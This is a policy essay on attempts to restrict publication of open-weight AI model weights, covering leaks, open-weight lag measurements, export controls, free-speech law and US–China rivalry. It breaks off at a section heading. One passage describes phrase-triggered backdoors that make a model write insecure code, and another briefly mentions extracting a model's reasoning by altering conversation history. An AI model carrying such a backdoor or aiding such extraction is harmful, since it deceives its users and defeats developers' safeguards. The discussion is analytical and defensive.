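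A rule against publication would be fairly easy to enforce against American companies. A company that has spent heavily to train a frontier model wants people to know who made it, so officials could easily identify who released it. The company also has money to pay fines and executives who can be prosecuted. But punishment would not undo the release, so the rule would have to work by deterring companies or making them wait for approval.

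### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta's first LLaMA model shows how quickly weights can leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights only to approved researchers, and within days the full model was on BitTorrent. U.S. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak in June 2023, three months before they announced their licensing framework. They thought Meta should have expected the leak, and asked how it had vetted the researchers and whether it had considered structured access through an API or a restricted environment of its own.

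Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) quoted a description of the leak as the first involving a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta said it would continue its open research practices. The senators also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA. The researchers soon took Alpaca offline because it gave false and troubling answers, but Meta could not withdraw LLaMA after the leak.

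The French company Mistral also had a model leak in January 2024, when Miqu appeared on the message board 4chan. Chief executive Arthur Mensch blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The file was a compressed copy of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. It was watermarked, which may help a company trace a leak but does not bring back the copies. Users' early tests still generally found the model as good as or better than Mixtral, the company's strongest open model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

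In both cases, the company had given copies of the weights to outsiders, which structured access is meant to avoid. The leaks are therefore strong evidence against sharing weights with trusted recipients, but much weaker evidence against keeping them on the developer's own servers.

Employees can also copy weights from developers' own servers, and hackers can break in and steal them. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) cites security research that describes weights as valuable assets at risk of theft. Theft may not spread the weights as widely as a leak, because a foreign intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep it to itself. The rule would then have failed to keep the weights from that government, but criminals and terrorists would still lack them.

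### How far behind are foreign open models?

Foreign developers can publish models without breaking any American rule or promise. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, free to download and use, the day after the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models. Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, reported that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model the day after Z.ai's release, built on Qwen, an open model from China's Alibaba. The order probably did not cause Z.ai's release, since the company had presumably trained GLM-5.2 well before then, but an order to an American company could not have prevented it either.

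How much this matters depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in a downloadable one. AISI estimated the lag for cyberattack skills by giving each model 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, with five attempts at each. For each open-weight model, it then looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched one released five months earlier.

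AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack on their own, mainly using a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack took 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a similar figure, 5.7 months, for the earlier GLM-5.

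These figures are less precise than they look. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier that had not been among the best at cyberattacks, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than AISI's headline range. AISI gave the network tests less weight because it had only a few. On the other hand, it did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

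The lag may also have grown since the closed models in these comparisons came out. In April 2026 two newer closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen, and AISI cautioned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat them. British and American government testers later examined Kimi K3 together and found it the best open-weight model they had tested for cyberattacks, but still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), which argues that open models had already closed the gap, therefore looks premature.

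### How much delay would a rule buy?

A simple calculation shows how leaks and foreign publication would combine. Suppose an American rule would keep a dangerous capability out of public hands for 24 months if nothing went wrong, and that the weights have about a 5 percent chance of leaking each month. The chance that they are still secret after *t* months is e^(−0.05*t*), which is about 55 percent after one year and 30 percent after two. Adding up these chances over the whole period gives the expected delay:

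(1 − e^(−0.05 × 24)) / 0.05 ≈ 14 months

If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model after 6 months, the rule can delay the capability by at most 6 months. Replacing 24 with 6 in the formula reduces the expected delay to about 5.2 months.

| | No leaks | 5 percent monthly leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| No foreign equivalent | 24 months | 14 months |
| Foreign equivalent after 6 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |

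Foreign publication alone cuts the rule's 24-month delay by 18 months, while leaks alone cut it by 10. If a foreign firm publishes an equivalent model after six months, even preventing every leak would add less than a month to the delay. Leaks alone would shorten the delay as much as foreign publication does only if the monthly chance of a leak more than tripled, to about 16 percent.

Only the six-month lag is based on a measurement, and that measurement covers only cyberattacks. AISI's range of four to seven months would give an expected delay of 3.6 to 5.9 months. The 24 months and the 5 percent are assumptions, since two well-known leaks are not enough to estimate a rate. The formula also assumes a constant risk of a leak, but in practice the risk would depend on how many people held the weights.

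Another assumption is that foreign developers would progress just as fast under the rule. If they rely on published American weights, as Mistral did when it built a model on Llama 2, keeping those weights private might slow them down. But an August 2026 article in Just Security argued that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress.

The calculated delay also applies only if the developer would otherwise have published at once. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already keep their most capable models closed, so a mandate would add no delay for those models unless a company later decided to publish. It would matter most for a company like Meta in 2023 and 2024, which wanted to give its best models away.

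### What defenders could do with a few months

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. A delay of 5.2 months is slightly more than one doubling, so a rule that achieved it for each new model would limit attackers who relied on open weights to tasks about half as long as they could otherwise complete.

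The benefit also depends on how fast defenders work. If organisations fixed 10 percent of their remaining weaknesses each month, to take an invented figure, they would have fixed about 42 percent after 5.2 months and 77 percent after 14. The shorter delay would still be useful, but it would leave most of the weaknesses in place.

Once an open model catches up, attackers can also use it cheaply. AISI calculated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's older Opus models, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

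A delay of a few months would help much less against a biological weapon, since a vaccine may take years to develop. The delay would be wasted if defenders could not use the closed models in the meantime, or if attackers could easily bypass those models' safeguards.

### The exclusion for published material

The executive branch might try to stop publication through export controls, but the existing rules make this difficult. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical information to other countries. However, *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR) excludes unclassified software and technology from those restrictions once they are available to the public with no limits on further distribution. Posting weights on a public website is therefore enough to take them outside the export rules, and the Biden administration's 2025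 rule did not change that.

But the exclusion is a regulation, and the government has made exceptions to it. It still controls some published encryption software, and it controls files posted online that are "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or similar machine to make a gun. Commerce added the gun exception in January 2020, while it was taking over responsibility for these files from the State Department. A court order delayed the transfer, which took full effect only in May 2021, according to a Federal Register notice (2021).

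The gun exception is the closest precedent for controlling published weights, because it depends on what a machine can do with a file, not on what a reader might learn from it. Commerce could probably write a similar exception for weights without new legislation, though it should expect a lawsuit. The exclusion applies only within the export system, so it would not have limited SB 1047 or the Romney bill, which would have regulated developers directly. It therefore helps explain why officials had no existing way to stop open releases, but not why legislators declined to give them one.

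### Are model weights speech?

A ban might also violate the First Amendment. The argument goes back to Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a Berkeley doctoral student in the 1990s. The State Department refused to let him publish the program or a paper describing it. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein traces the rest of the dispute in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024).

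Bernstein sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the First Amendment protected Snuffle's source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas, much as economists use graphs. They took no position on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government settled before they ruled. The opinion has no legal force, though people still cite it for the slogan "code is speech".

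Two other appeals courts went further in one respect, but neither gave programmers an unlimited right to publish. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, but that the government can restrict it for good enough reasons. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that programmers could communicate through both source code and object code. It still upheld a ban on distributing a program for unlocking DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program made computers do.

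Even if weights are speech, the government could win by showing that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing mass casualties is clearly an important interest. It would be harder to show that officials needed to ban publication and could not protect the public in some less restrictive way, and the thin evidence on marginal risk would help the challengers on this point.

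Rozenshtein argues that weights do not normally count as speech, because even an expert cannot read billions of numbers and understand what they mean, and people share them mainly so that computers can run the model. Trevino and Nikolich also consider sharing weights to be conduct rather than speech. However, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to NTIA warning that export controls on publishing weights could hinder scientific discussion. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), sent to the same inquiry, argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power over open models.

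Rozenshtein's argument is stronger for commercial releases than for research. Scientists use software to study weights and work out how models behave, and AISI notes that some safety research requires access to weights. Rozenshtein replies that the main use of weights is still to run the model, but accepts some exceptions. One would be publishing weights as a protest against AI regulation. Another might be a restriction so broad that it kept people from using a model at all, because users may have their own right to use one.

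In February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, adopted a test that fits this distinction. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes designs for 3D-printed guns, had challenged a New Jersey law against giving unlicensed residents files that can program a printer to make a gun. The court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". Judges must consider what kind of code it is, who is sharing it with whom, and for what purpose. The company lost because it had not explained what its files contained or how people used them, so the court did not decide whether the files were speech.

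The ghost gun ruling confirmed that code can qualify for constitutional protection, and Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggested that the decision had improved technology companies' chances of getting it. But model weights are an unpromising candidate under the court's test. A laboratory that shared a small model with other researchers to demonstrate a finding would have a reasonable claim, while a company that released a finished model for millions of people to run would have a much weaker one.

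The Supreme Court may yet change the test. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked it to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code" without further proof that the code is expressive. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the justices requested a response, and the state filed its opposition on November 25 (docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). By early December, the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case. A ruling for the company would not settle whether model weights are communicative.

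Some opponents of regulation want a broader argument than "code is speech". In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who was looking for cases to show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are all protected expression. No court has gone that far. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Courts that allow officials to license speech generally require clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to a judge. A flat ban like Gladstone AI's would be harder to defend than a licence that officials could refuse only after tests had found a specific danger.

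There is little sign that the First Amendment defeated any of the proposals. None became law, so no court had to rule on one, and Newsom's veto message did not raise the issue. Concern about the First Amendment may have discouraged officials from proposing stricter rules, but that would be hard to show.

### Points of control after publication

Defenders of regulation can reply that an imperfect rule can still be useful, and that governments can apply pressure elsewhere. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

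Very few organisations can train a frontier model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a count of 59 significant AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China, and one each from France and the United Kingdom. An American mandate could therefore reach the developers of most of these models, but more than a third came from other countries. Because most of the capable open models are Chinese, Hedlin wants the United States to fund safer open models of its own instead of banning open models.

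Hosting sites offer some control over published weights. If Hugging Face removed a dangerous model, casual users would find it harder to get, and software that downloads it automatically from the site would stop working. A determined attacker would look for another copy. Removal would therefore hinder the least skilled people most, and they might also be the people a capable model would help most.

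Cloud companies could do more to enforce a mandate, because the largest open models need specialised hardware that most users have to rent. The government could require these companies to check who is running certain models, or to refuse to run them. Stout argues that firms providing access to a model are often in the best position to act on misuse. But attackers could rent computers abroad, and some smaller open models run on a personal device. Cloud companies would also have to monitor their customers more closely, which would take away some of the privacy that attracts people to open weights. They could still easily miss an attack that used only a few dollars' worth of computing, since it would look much like any other small job.

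Controls on advanced chips work earlier, by making it harder for foreign developers to train a competitive model. In the calculation above, lengthening the foreign lag from 6 to 12 months would raise the expected delay from 5.2 to about 9 months, while preventing every leak would add less than one month. Whether chip controls could lengthen the lag that much is disputed, and Stout wants the government to abandon export controls that impose serious costs without meeting their aims.

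Another approach is to regulate what developers do before they release a model, but not how they release it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that every developer should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level, whether or not it publishes the weights. This duty would be easiest to enforce against companies that do business in the United States. A foreign lab that only posted files online would have little reason to comply, so the government would still need help from cloud companies and hosting sites to limit the use of the lab's models.

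## Did rivalry with China change the question?

American politicians have cited competition with China as a reason both to restrict open weights and to promote them. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly worried that Chinese companies or the Chinese military would download American models. After January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model nearly as good as the best American ones, they worried more that the rest of the world would download Chinese models.

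These worries support opposite policies. A government that fears losing its technology to a rival will want its own companies to keep their model weights private, but if it fears that the rival's models will become the world's standard, it will want those companies to publish the weights.

### The ENFORCE Act

The *ENFORCE Act* (2024), a House bill, came closest to turning the fear of arming China into an export control on model weights. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on May 8 with another Republican and two Democrats. The bill would have let the president require Americans to get a Commerce Department licence before exporting a "covered" AI system, and it defined AI systems to include their weights.

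The ENFORCE Act would have covered any AI system whose capabilities posed a serious risk to national security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automating cyberattacks. It would also have covered systems that someone could foreseeably modify to have such capabilities. A developer's safeguards would not have exempted a system, whereas the Romney bill left unclear whether reviewers should assume that users would remove them. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write a permanent definition of covered systems.

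The ENFORCE Act did not mention open source, and people disagreed about whether it covered publication. McCaul told the committee that it would let officials control closed systems without "affecting open-source models", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). A letter from the ACLU (2024) and three allied groups warned that the Commerce Department could use it to "effectively ban online publication", because anything posted online is available abroad. The groups doubted that the existing exclusion for published software would help, because it requires unrestricted distribution and many supposedly open models have licences that limit their use. They asked Congress to make clear that the exclusion covered open AI systems.

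In September, the Foundation for American Innovation and several other groups supporting the bill replied in FAI's *Coalition Letter* (2024) that Commerce already exempted open-source technology and did not treat publication as an export. This was a fair description of the existing rules, but the bill would have extended the licensing power to items "not subject to control" under those rules. The critics therefore read the text more accurately, though McCaul may have been right about how officials would use it. The supporters also argued that nobody would specialise an open-source system for something like bioweapon design, but general-purpose models can acquire dangerous skills without anyone specialising them.

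SIIA (2024), a software industry trade association, raised a more practical objection. It argued that AI systems are difficult to license because engineers constantly fine-tune them. It also noted that a federal commission on AI and national security had recommended export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment rather than on models.

The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 on May 22, 2024. The full House had not voted on it by September, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The committee vote shows that members of both parties were willing to give officials power over weights when the sponsor presented this as a measure against China. They might not have accepted a ban on open release, since McCaul had assured them that the bill was not one.

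### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known evidence for this fear came that November, when Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The article described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. They had fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, one of Meta's smaller models, to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Researchers at a Chinese state aviation company had also used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare, and another paper described using Llama 2 in policing.

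Meta said its licence did not permit any of this, but it had little power to enforce it. The case shows that licence terms do not keep published weights from a foreign military, but it is much weaker evidence that the weights gave China an important advantage. The ChatBIT researchers used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Pineau had an interest in playing the matter down, but Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do, and the paper did not specify whether anyone had put it into service.

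William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that the United States could keep the technology from China at all, because the two countries' scientists collaborate so closely. That is a reason to doubt the value of restricting model weights, but a finished model saves a rival more work than a research paper does.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued on January 13, 2025, responded to fear of China by controlling exports of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it still allowed companies to publish weights. According to Caixin's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that sending advanced models anywhere outside the United States, even to an ally, made it more likely that countries such as China would obtain them.

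By that reasoning, publishing a model's weights would be the riskiest export of all. BIS justified exempting published weights by noting that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. This was a judgement about the models of early 2025, and officials could have revised it as open models improved.

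The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so a Chinese laboratory could have lifted an American export control by publishing a better model. The exemption made some sense, since there is little point in guarding a model when a stronger one is openly available, but it would have let foreign developers partly determine what the rule covered.

China's commerce ministry condemned the rule the day it came out, saying it would harm companies around the world, including American ones, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Commerce Department said it was doing so because the rule burdened companies and offended the countries it placed in a lower tier. The withdrawal ended federal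 controls on closed weights but did not affect open weights.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek published R1 on January 20, 2025, a week after BIS issued the rule. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it under a permissive licence. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared developers would need fewer of its chips. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

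The low cost attracted the most attention. DeepSeek put the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million, a figure that left out earlier experiments and the price of the chips. The amount of computation matters more for the American proposals. Training takes roughly six operations for each active weight and each token, or fragment of text. V3 uses 37 billion weights at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

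6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a thirtieth of 10^26. R1's additional training would not have made up the difference, so R1 would have fallen far below the compute thresholds in SB 1047 and the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. Most of the American proposals would not have covered R1, the model that changed the American debate, even if an American company had made it.

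American politicians and companies drew different lessons from R1. Nine days after its release, Senator Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would have banned trade in AI technology between the two countries and prohibited Americans from doing AI research with Chinese institutions or investing in Chinese AI. Critics pointed out that someone who downloaded R1 might have faced up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law.

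Two days after Hawley introduced the bill, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models that August.

The Trump administration adopted the case for openness in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan argued that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and academic research, and that America needed leading open models built on American values. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, which ruled out a structured access mandate as federal policy. It also recommended giving start-ups and academics easier access to computing power, and promoting open models to smaller businesses.

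Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts by officials during 2025 to discourage or block the use of Chinese models. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation stopped all four. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. Security officials considered a public warning, and the White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

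### Could R1 have defeated the mandates?

DeepSeek's R1 came too late to defeat most of the mandates. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 almost four months before R1's release, and the ENFORCE Act and the Romney bill lapsed on January 3, 2025, 17 days before the release. Gladstone AI published its plan and the Center for AI Policy published its first model bill in the first half of 2024, but Congress had adopted neither when R1 came out. BIS had also written the federal exemption for open weights into the Diffusion Rule by then.

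Competition with China could still have made officials reluctant to restrict weights in 2024, before R1. China already had capable open models, including Alibaba's Qwen series, and NTIA warned that July that restrictions would achieve little if other countries kept publishing model weights. But the same rivalry also motivated the ENFORCE Act, so its overall effect that year is unclear.

DeepSeek's R1 better explains why so few of the proposals came back. After its release, an American politician who wanted to restrict open weights in general had to explain why the United States should leave open-weight models to DeepSeek and Alibaba. Of the bills that followed, Hawley and Blumenthal's required testing, and Hawley's decoupling bill dealt with trade with China alone.

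R1's influence is hard to separate from that of the 2024 election. Trump took office on the day DeepSeek published R1 and revoked Biden's AI order within hours. He had promised to do so during the campaign, so his administration would probably have been hostile to licensing even without R1. Altman's change of mind is better evidence that R1 itself mattered, because OpenAI was responding to competition as well as to politics. The Action Plan's emphasis on global standards also reads like a response to Chinese competition, though an administration that disliked regulation had other reasons to take the same position.

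### The debate over Kimi K3

The argument shifted again in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models* that it was the largest open-weight model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire said it was probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one.

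Moonshot had a commercial reason to give away K3's weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days because it ran out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own machines, so it could spread much further than Moonshot's servers allowed.

Some of the officials who had blocked the 2025 measures had left the administration by then. According to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, Treasury Secretary Bessent, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, spent weeks debating options that included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models.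 After protests from Silicon Valley, including the industry's open-weights letter, the administration dropped these ideas for the time being and focused on making American models more competitive.

In public, officials distinguished between open weights and theft. They accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but large-scale covert distillation "unacceptable". Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. The distinction let the administration threaten Chinese companies over how they made their models without objecting to open weights.

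The accusation also exposes a limit of structured access. Fable is a closed model, so if Moonshot did copy it, keeping the weights private did not stop a Chinese company from acquiring much of its capability. Developers would also have to control who uses the service. Anthropic tightened its controls, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one that prevents users from altering a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning. How much Moonshot gained from distillation is disputed. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites two sceptics, Dean Ball and the researcher Nathan Lambert. Ball worked for OpenAI by then and had no obvious reason to excuse a Chinese competitor.

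Uren thought in July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. As of mid-October it had not done so over distillation, according to Zhou. It did restrict federal agencies' use of Chinese AI. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates an order against DeepSeek to late July, though the Department of Homeland Security did not make it public until October 19. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) also describes the order as a ban on that company. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), said more broadly that it told agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products. The ministry also protested against recent American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets.

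Restrictions on computing power may slow Chinese open models more than any of this. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that Moonshot usually makes a major release every six months. The company expected that gap to grow to at least 12 months if it lost all access to overseas computing.

### Dependence on Chinese weights

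The spread of Chinese models is a serious argument for more control. A developer could train a hidden backdoor into a model so that it behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, then does something harmful such as writing insecure code. Nobody can reliably find such a trigger by inspecting the weights. A model can also carry political censorship into the products that companies build on it. And if American businesses come to rely on free Chinese models, the Chinese government could cut off the supply.

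These risks are real, but some are smaller for open weights than for a Chinese chatbot or API. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not have to send its data to China. Beijing cannot switch off copies that people already have. If new releases stopped, American users would be left with ageing models, which is much less damaging than suddenly losing service. Uren noted that Chinese open models also meet a need that closed American models did not. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, and it helped analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

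The case for control also supports different rules from those proposed in 2023 and 2024. A government worried about backdoors can keep foreign models out of its own agencies, as Washington did with DeepSeek, or require tests before companies use them in sensitive systems. Forbidding American developers to publish their models would do nothing about a backdoor in a Chinese one. It would probably increase dependence on foreign models, since businesses that want to run models on their own machines would have fewer American ones to choose from.

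Compulsory testing is the best way to reconcile the two concerns. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model, Chinese or American, to pass safety tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before entering the American market. This would avoid giving Chinese developers an advantage over American ones, at least among law-abiding customers. It would do much less to stop criminals, who could still download a model that had failed.

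### China's draft export controls

Chinese officials had also been discussing limits on foreign access to their country's most advanced models since June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from a light registration system to keeping the best future models inside China. On October 16 the government published a draft covering 23 AI technologies, with comments due by November 15.

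According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, the draft restricts a model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed the size limit. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, is below it but ranks in the top ten.

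These models largely escape the controls because their developers have already published them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, as well as foreign use through APIs, websites and apps. The draft therefore mainly covers private transfers of unpublished models, for example when a company licenses one to a foreign buyer or installs it on servers abroad. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the size limit and closed, so it gets no exemption for published technology.

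The result is very similar to the American rule that Beijing had condemned 21 months earlier. Both used a threshold of 10^26 operations and controlled closed weights but not published ones. Both governments seem to have concluded that the influence their companies gain by giving models away is worth more than the secrecy they lose.

The draft is less clear about unpublished models. It promises simplified licensing for exports of open-source technology, which implies that some of those exports will need a licence. If publishing a powerful model for the first time counts as an export that needs a licence, Chinese developers would need permission to release the weights, and officials could refuse. China would then have something close to the licensing rules that American proposals failed to establish. If publishing a model instead exempts it from the controls, developers could avoid them by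 posting the weights online.

Opponents of mandates in the United States rely on the claim that Chinese laboratories will publish their models anyway. A Chinese licensing system that held back dangerous models would weaken this objection, though it would also give American companies a chance to win users by publishing more. Uren expected Beijing to become less comfortable with open release as models got better at hacking, since Chinese officials are not libertarians. China's commerce ministry gave preventing misuse as one reason for the draft, and mentioned systems that write and modify malicious software on their own.

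### What an agreement would change

If the two governments agreed to keep certain capabilities private, a mandate in either country would be much more effective. Under the earlier assumptions about leaks and foreign publication, the average delay could increase from about 5 months to as much as 14, though the gain would be smaller if a developer in a third country caught up.

An agreement could also make companies more willing to accept a restriction, if they knew that their foreign competitors faced the same one. At present, an American company that withholds a model risks losing users to a Chinese competitor, and a Chinese laboratory that does so risks losing them to other Chinese laboratories and to American open models.

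Compliance would be easier to check than in most arms control, because inspectors could see that a model was available for download without entering a data centre. But they would discover a violation only when the weights were already public, so the agreement would have to rely on deterrence. Either government could also break it less visibly by letting a company "leak" a model and denying responsibility.

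China would give up more than the United States in an agreement to restrict open release, because its leading laboratories depend on open release to win users abroad, while the leading American ones already sell access to closed models. Beijing might ask for something in return, such as easier access to advanced chips, which many people in Washington would refuse. The two governments would also have to agree on which capabilities were too dangerous to publish, and each might suspect the other of choosing a threshold that suited its own companies.

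The United States and China have begun to address related problems. AsiaOne reported that they had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons and, in September 2026, had set up a dialogue and a channel to communicate about incidents involving advanced AI. An agreement on model weights could build on this without a joint regulator. Each government could license its own developers' most dangerous open releases, use similar tests, and tell the other when it refused a release. China's draft might already provide the legal basis for this, depending on how officials interpret it, but the United States would need a new rule.

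## Did the mandates fail because no catastrophe had happened?

When the mandates failed, nobody had publicly traced a disaster to an open-weight model. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), by Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, calls it "a commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. On this view, a dramatic event angers the public, and that pushes politicians to act. A competing view, capture theory, holds that regulation tends to serve the industries it covers. If the crisis explanation applies here, the lobbying against SB 1047 may have mattered less than it seemed, because the bill's supporters had no disaster to point to.

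### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known version of the theory in 1984. He described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: the problems officials could take up, the proposals experts and advocates have worked out, and politics, including which party holds power and what officials think the public wants. A major change becomes possible when officials are paying attention to a problem, have a workable proposal and see a reason to adopt it. Kingdon called this a window of opportunity. These windows close quickly, so advocates who start drafting after a crisis are often too late.

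A disaster can open a policy window, and Kingdon called such a disaster a focusing event. Thomas Birkland later tightened the definition. Under his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it causes harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm is concentrated, or could be, in one place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Harm that builds up slowly does not fit this definition, and officials usually notice it through statistics. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, applies the definition to the COVID-19 pandemic and concludes that even COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event, partly because experts had expected a pandemic.

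Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will change policy. Many disasters get attention but change no policy, and DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that windows for policy change open more often after repeated experience than after a single event. This makes the theory hard to refute, since anyone can say that a disaster that produced no law was not focusing enough. The theory is easier to test on the content of laws. If a disaster works by drawing attention to a particular problem, legislators should mostly act on that problem and neglect related ones.

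### Two drug disasters

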